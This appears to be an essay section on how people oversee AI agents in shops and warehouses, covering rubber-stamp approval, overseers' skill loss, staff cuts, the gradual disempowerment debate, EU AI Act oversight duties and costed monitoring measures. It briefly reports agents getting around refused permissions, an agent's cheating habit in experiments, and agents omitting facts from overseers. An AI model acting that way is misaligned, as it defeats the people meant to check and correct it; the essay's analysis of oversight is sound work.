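*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of people who work in software, gives a less reassuring explanation. Participants said they had given up reviewing some information because they were tired, short of time or had too much to read. Agents that are refused permission also sometimes look for another way to do the task. An overseer who sees an agent get around a refusal may stop refusing.

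*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more agent actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. This is evidence that they oversee agents differently rather than less. Agents also ask for guidance more often as tasks become more complex. Someone who intervenes only when it matters could be a good overseer despite a low override rate.

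A high override rate is no better a target than a low one. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output. Staff under such a rule might change good decisions to look attentive. If independent checks at many companies found that wrong decisions reliably became rarer as override rates fell, the override rate would be a better measure than predicted here.

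### Prediction 3: overseers will lose the ability to judge before anyone notices

The accountants at AccComp lost much of their skill over seven years without any obvious trouble. Bainbridge described a similar risk in automated plants, where the people watching the controls were often former manual operators. The plants were relying on skills that the next generation would not have. Many of the first people to oversee agents will have done the work themselves, so companies may misjudge how well later overseers without that experience can oversee them.

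Agents also make more decisions than people can check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who face too many requests start approving them by reflex and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

The rarer serious mistakes are, the harder it is to notice when an overseer gets worse at catching them. Suppose an overseer reviews 20 decisions a day, 250 days a year, and one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong. The overseer will see about five serious mistakes a year. Someone who catches 80% of them will miss one, and someone who catches 40% will miss three. The company may not learn about the missed mistakes until one causes damage. If it added 50 known errors to the year's reviews, the first person would catch about 40 and the second about 20, and the difference would be obvious.

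However, judging a decision may take less skill than making it. The Stockholm baristas didn't need to know how to manage a café to see that 120 eggs were useless without a stove. An overseer can also ask an agent to explain its decisions. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and argues that checking a prediction can be harder than making one. Both views are plausible, because absurd orders are easy to spot, while an order that is 15% too large may look fine to anyone who hasn't planned stock recently.

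Repeated tests with known errors would show who is right. The prediction is wrong if people who only oversee the work keep catching as many errors as people who still do it, or if managers usually notice a decline before it causes a failure.

### Prediction 4: failures will follow staff cuts more than the arrival of the agent

Companies often install a system first and cut staff later. Until the cuts, the people who used to make the decisions are still there to correct the system's decisions. If they can fix an AI agent's typical mistakes, failures should rise after they leave.

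The rise may not begin with the first job cut. Suppose the agent's mistakes require 90 repairs a day, and ten workers each have time for 12. Together they can make 120, so the company can lose two workers and still have capacity for 96. With seven workers, capacity falls to 84, and six mistakes a day go unrepaired. With five workers, 30 go unrepaired. Managers who cut one job at a time would see no harm from the first two cuts and might reasonably expect none from the third.

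Hershey is a partial counterexample because its new software caused trouble almost as soon as the company switched it on. Warehouse workers couldn't fix orders that never reached them. The prediction therefore covers only mistakes that people on site can see and fix, and an agent may make many that they can't.

An agent may also learn from the repairs. A barista who explains why the café can't use the eggs may help Mona avoid the same mistake, so there may be less to repair by the time the barista leaves. The evidence on this is thin, and neither Commonwealth Bank nor Klarna provides a good test. A chain of shops could test the prediction by installing an agent and cutting staff on different dates at each site. If failures rose when the agent arrived but not after the cuts, the prediction would be wrong.

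### Prediction 5: agents' own know-how will be hard to see and easy to lose

An agent that runs a shop for a year will learn things about it. It will record some of them in notes, but how it uses the notes depends on the model. If the company replaces the model, it can keep the notes and still lose a practice. For example, the old model might have followed the note "check deliveries from Lind" by counting the cartons before paying, while the new one checks only that the delivery has arrived.

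Luna's trouble with its staff handbook showed that storing a rule is not enough. In Vaid's experiments, the habit of cheating mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Useful habits could disappear the same way.

Overseers may not know which habits matter. Bainbridge argued that for people to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Publishing every step an agent takes may not help, because people stop reading, as the participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* did.

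An agent's notes, however, are far easier to copy than a foreman's memory. If the old model is still available, the company can give both models the same 100 past situations and examine every case where their decisions differ, which it can't do with a retired foreman. Replacing a model may therefore do less damage than losing a long-serving manager. The prediction would be wrong if companies replaced models, kept the notes and found no loss in decisions that depend on knowing the site. They should measure these decisions separately, because a new model's better general ability could hide the loss.

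### Agents that know the site better than managers

Most of these predictions assume that people on site know things the agent does not, which may become less true. A manager who spent five minutes a day asking each of 200 workers what had gone wrong would need almost 17 hours. An agent can hold all the conversations at once and notice that three people on different shifts mentioned the same faulty label. The workers' time would still cost about €417 a day at €25 an hour, so the company might prefer shorter conversations. But many managers know little about their staff or the floor, so an agent could learn less this way and still know more than they do.

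If workers tell the agent about its mistakes instead of quietly fixing them, fewer repairs will stay hidden, and staff cuts will bring fewer surprises. Much of what older software missed would then be a poor guide to what agents will miss.

Workers won't tell an agent everything, though. Someone who scans copied barcodes to meet a target has good reason not to tell the agent that sets the target. Other facts, like the missing stove, seem too obvious to mention, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. None of the trials in shops and cafés compared the agent's information about its site with what a manager would have known. A company could do this by asking the agent and a manager the same 20 questions each week, such as which dock doors are out of use, and checking their answers on site.

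A well-informed agent would also be harder to oversee. If everything the overseer knows comes from the agent, the overseer can't tell what the agent has left out. Green argues that people should mostly leave a decision to an algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, because more human involvement could make the results worse. This seems right for choosing a picking route, but dismissing a worker requires more discretion, even if the agent has all the facts.

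### If many organizations hand decisions to agents

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a related argument to whole societies. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because neither can run without human work. If AI takes over that work, people lose wages and bargaining power, and companies and governments have less reason to serve them. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that don't, and companies may stop training people for tasks they expect AI to take over.

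Workers' repairs are a small example of the influence people have when an organization needs them. A clerk who refuses a harmful instruction changes what the shop does, even with no formal say in how it is run.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that some people would still own the companies and could earn or tax the income that AI produces. It argues that a few people would probably become very powerful, but humanity as a whole would lose control only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its users did not share. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. *Also very rough response* replies that the disempowerment argument does not require misalignment in this ordinary sense, because it holds even if AI does what its developers want and approve.

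Another criticism, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), is that such scenarios leave out conflict and collective resistance. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts after its union challenged the bank's figures, which is a modest example of such resistance.

People can respond in time only if they notice what is happening. If the first three predictions are right, agents' results may look good and overrides may become rare while people lose the ability to judge. This weakens the case for waiting. But the evidence from warehouses and shops mostly concerns whether decisions are competent, not whose interests they serve, so it offers little support for the larger claim that humanity could permanently lose control.

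People could also lose influence before agents work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. This would complicate one of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. An agent's decision could count as a human one if a tired manager approved it without scrutiny.

### What Article 14 requires

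A company is less likely to lose business by paying for oversight if its competitors have to pay for it too. In the European Union, the AI Act will require oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

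- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law published that July postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new start dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, and August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products.

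The amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* generally exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. An AI agent's exemption may depend on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

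Many of the decisions that depend on local knowledge will probably fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a logistics company whose software assigns shifts using workers' punctuality, ratings and record of accepting shifts. That system is high-risk, but software that tracks parcels and reports possible errors to an employee is not. An agent that hires staff would probably be covered, but one that only orders eggs or plans picking routes probably would not.

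Article 14 gives overseers the power to intervene but does not expressly require anyone to measure whether they catch mistakes. Making people aware of over-reliance may do little to prevent it, since Green cites research in which it persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. A company could meet the listed requirements and still have overseers who no longer know the work.

### What an overseer could do, and at what cost

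In a hypothetical warehouse run by an AI agent, 200 workers each work 1,750 hours a year at €25 an hour, so labor costs €8.75 million a year. People override 60 of the agent's decisions a day. The costs below assume 250 working days a year.

**Recording the reasons for overrides** would show which facts the agent lacks. If each reason takes 30 seconds to enter, this takes half an hour a day and costs about €3,100 a year. Allegheny County has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but Green says researchers still need to evaluate such rules. The extra effort may discourage people from overriding, so the company should also ask for reasons in a random sample of approvals. For some decisions, it could ask overseers for their own answer before they see the agent's, which Green reports can improve joint decisions.

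Someone could check the floor independently by visiting 20 randomly chosen places a day and comparing what is there with the agent's records. At six minutes each, this costs €12,500 a year. The agent should not choose the places, and the list should include parts of the building missing from its records. About 400 checks a month could estimate a 5% error rate to within roughly two percentage points, which is enough to notice a rise to 10% but not a rise to 6%.

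**Some work should stay under human direction.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators take control briefly in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Classroom teaching alone was not enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends regular work without AI and moving people between assisted and unassisted tasks. If people direct 5% of the warehouse's work and that work takes 5% more labor, the cost is 0.25% of the wage bill, or about €21,900 a year. Including new staff is especially important because they have no old skills to maintain.

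Together these measures would cost about €37,500 a year, or 0.43% of wages. Overseeing every decision would cost far more. A competitor that skipped the measures would have only a small cost advantage, and none if the measures prevented enough mistakes. But the savings from preventing mistakes are uncertain, and a manager under pressure to cut costs this year may not wait for them.

Before cutting staff, a company should test how it runs when employees stop fixing mistakes that they normally correct without reporting. If it plans to cut 20 of its 200 jobs, those 20 people could spend ten working days recording mistakes instead of fixing them, stepping in only to prevent an injury or a serious loss. The other 180 would work as usual and log their own repairs. Delaying the cuts for the test would cost €35,000 in wages, while the cuts are supposed to save €875,000 a year.

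The 20 observers would have a reason to exaggerate the agent's mistakes, so someone without a stake in the result should check a sample of their reports. The company should also repeat the test at a busy time, because a warehouse that manages without the observers in February may still need them in December.
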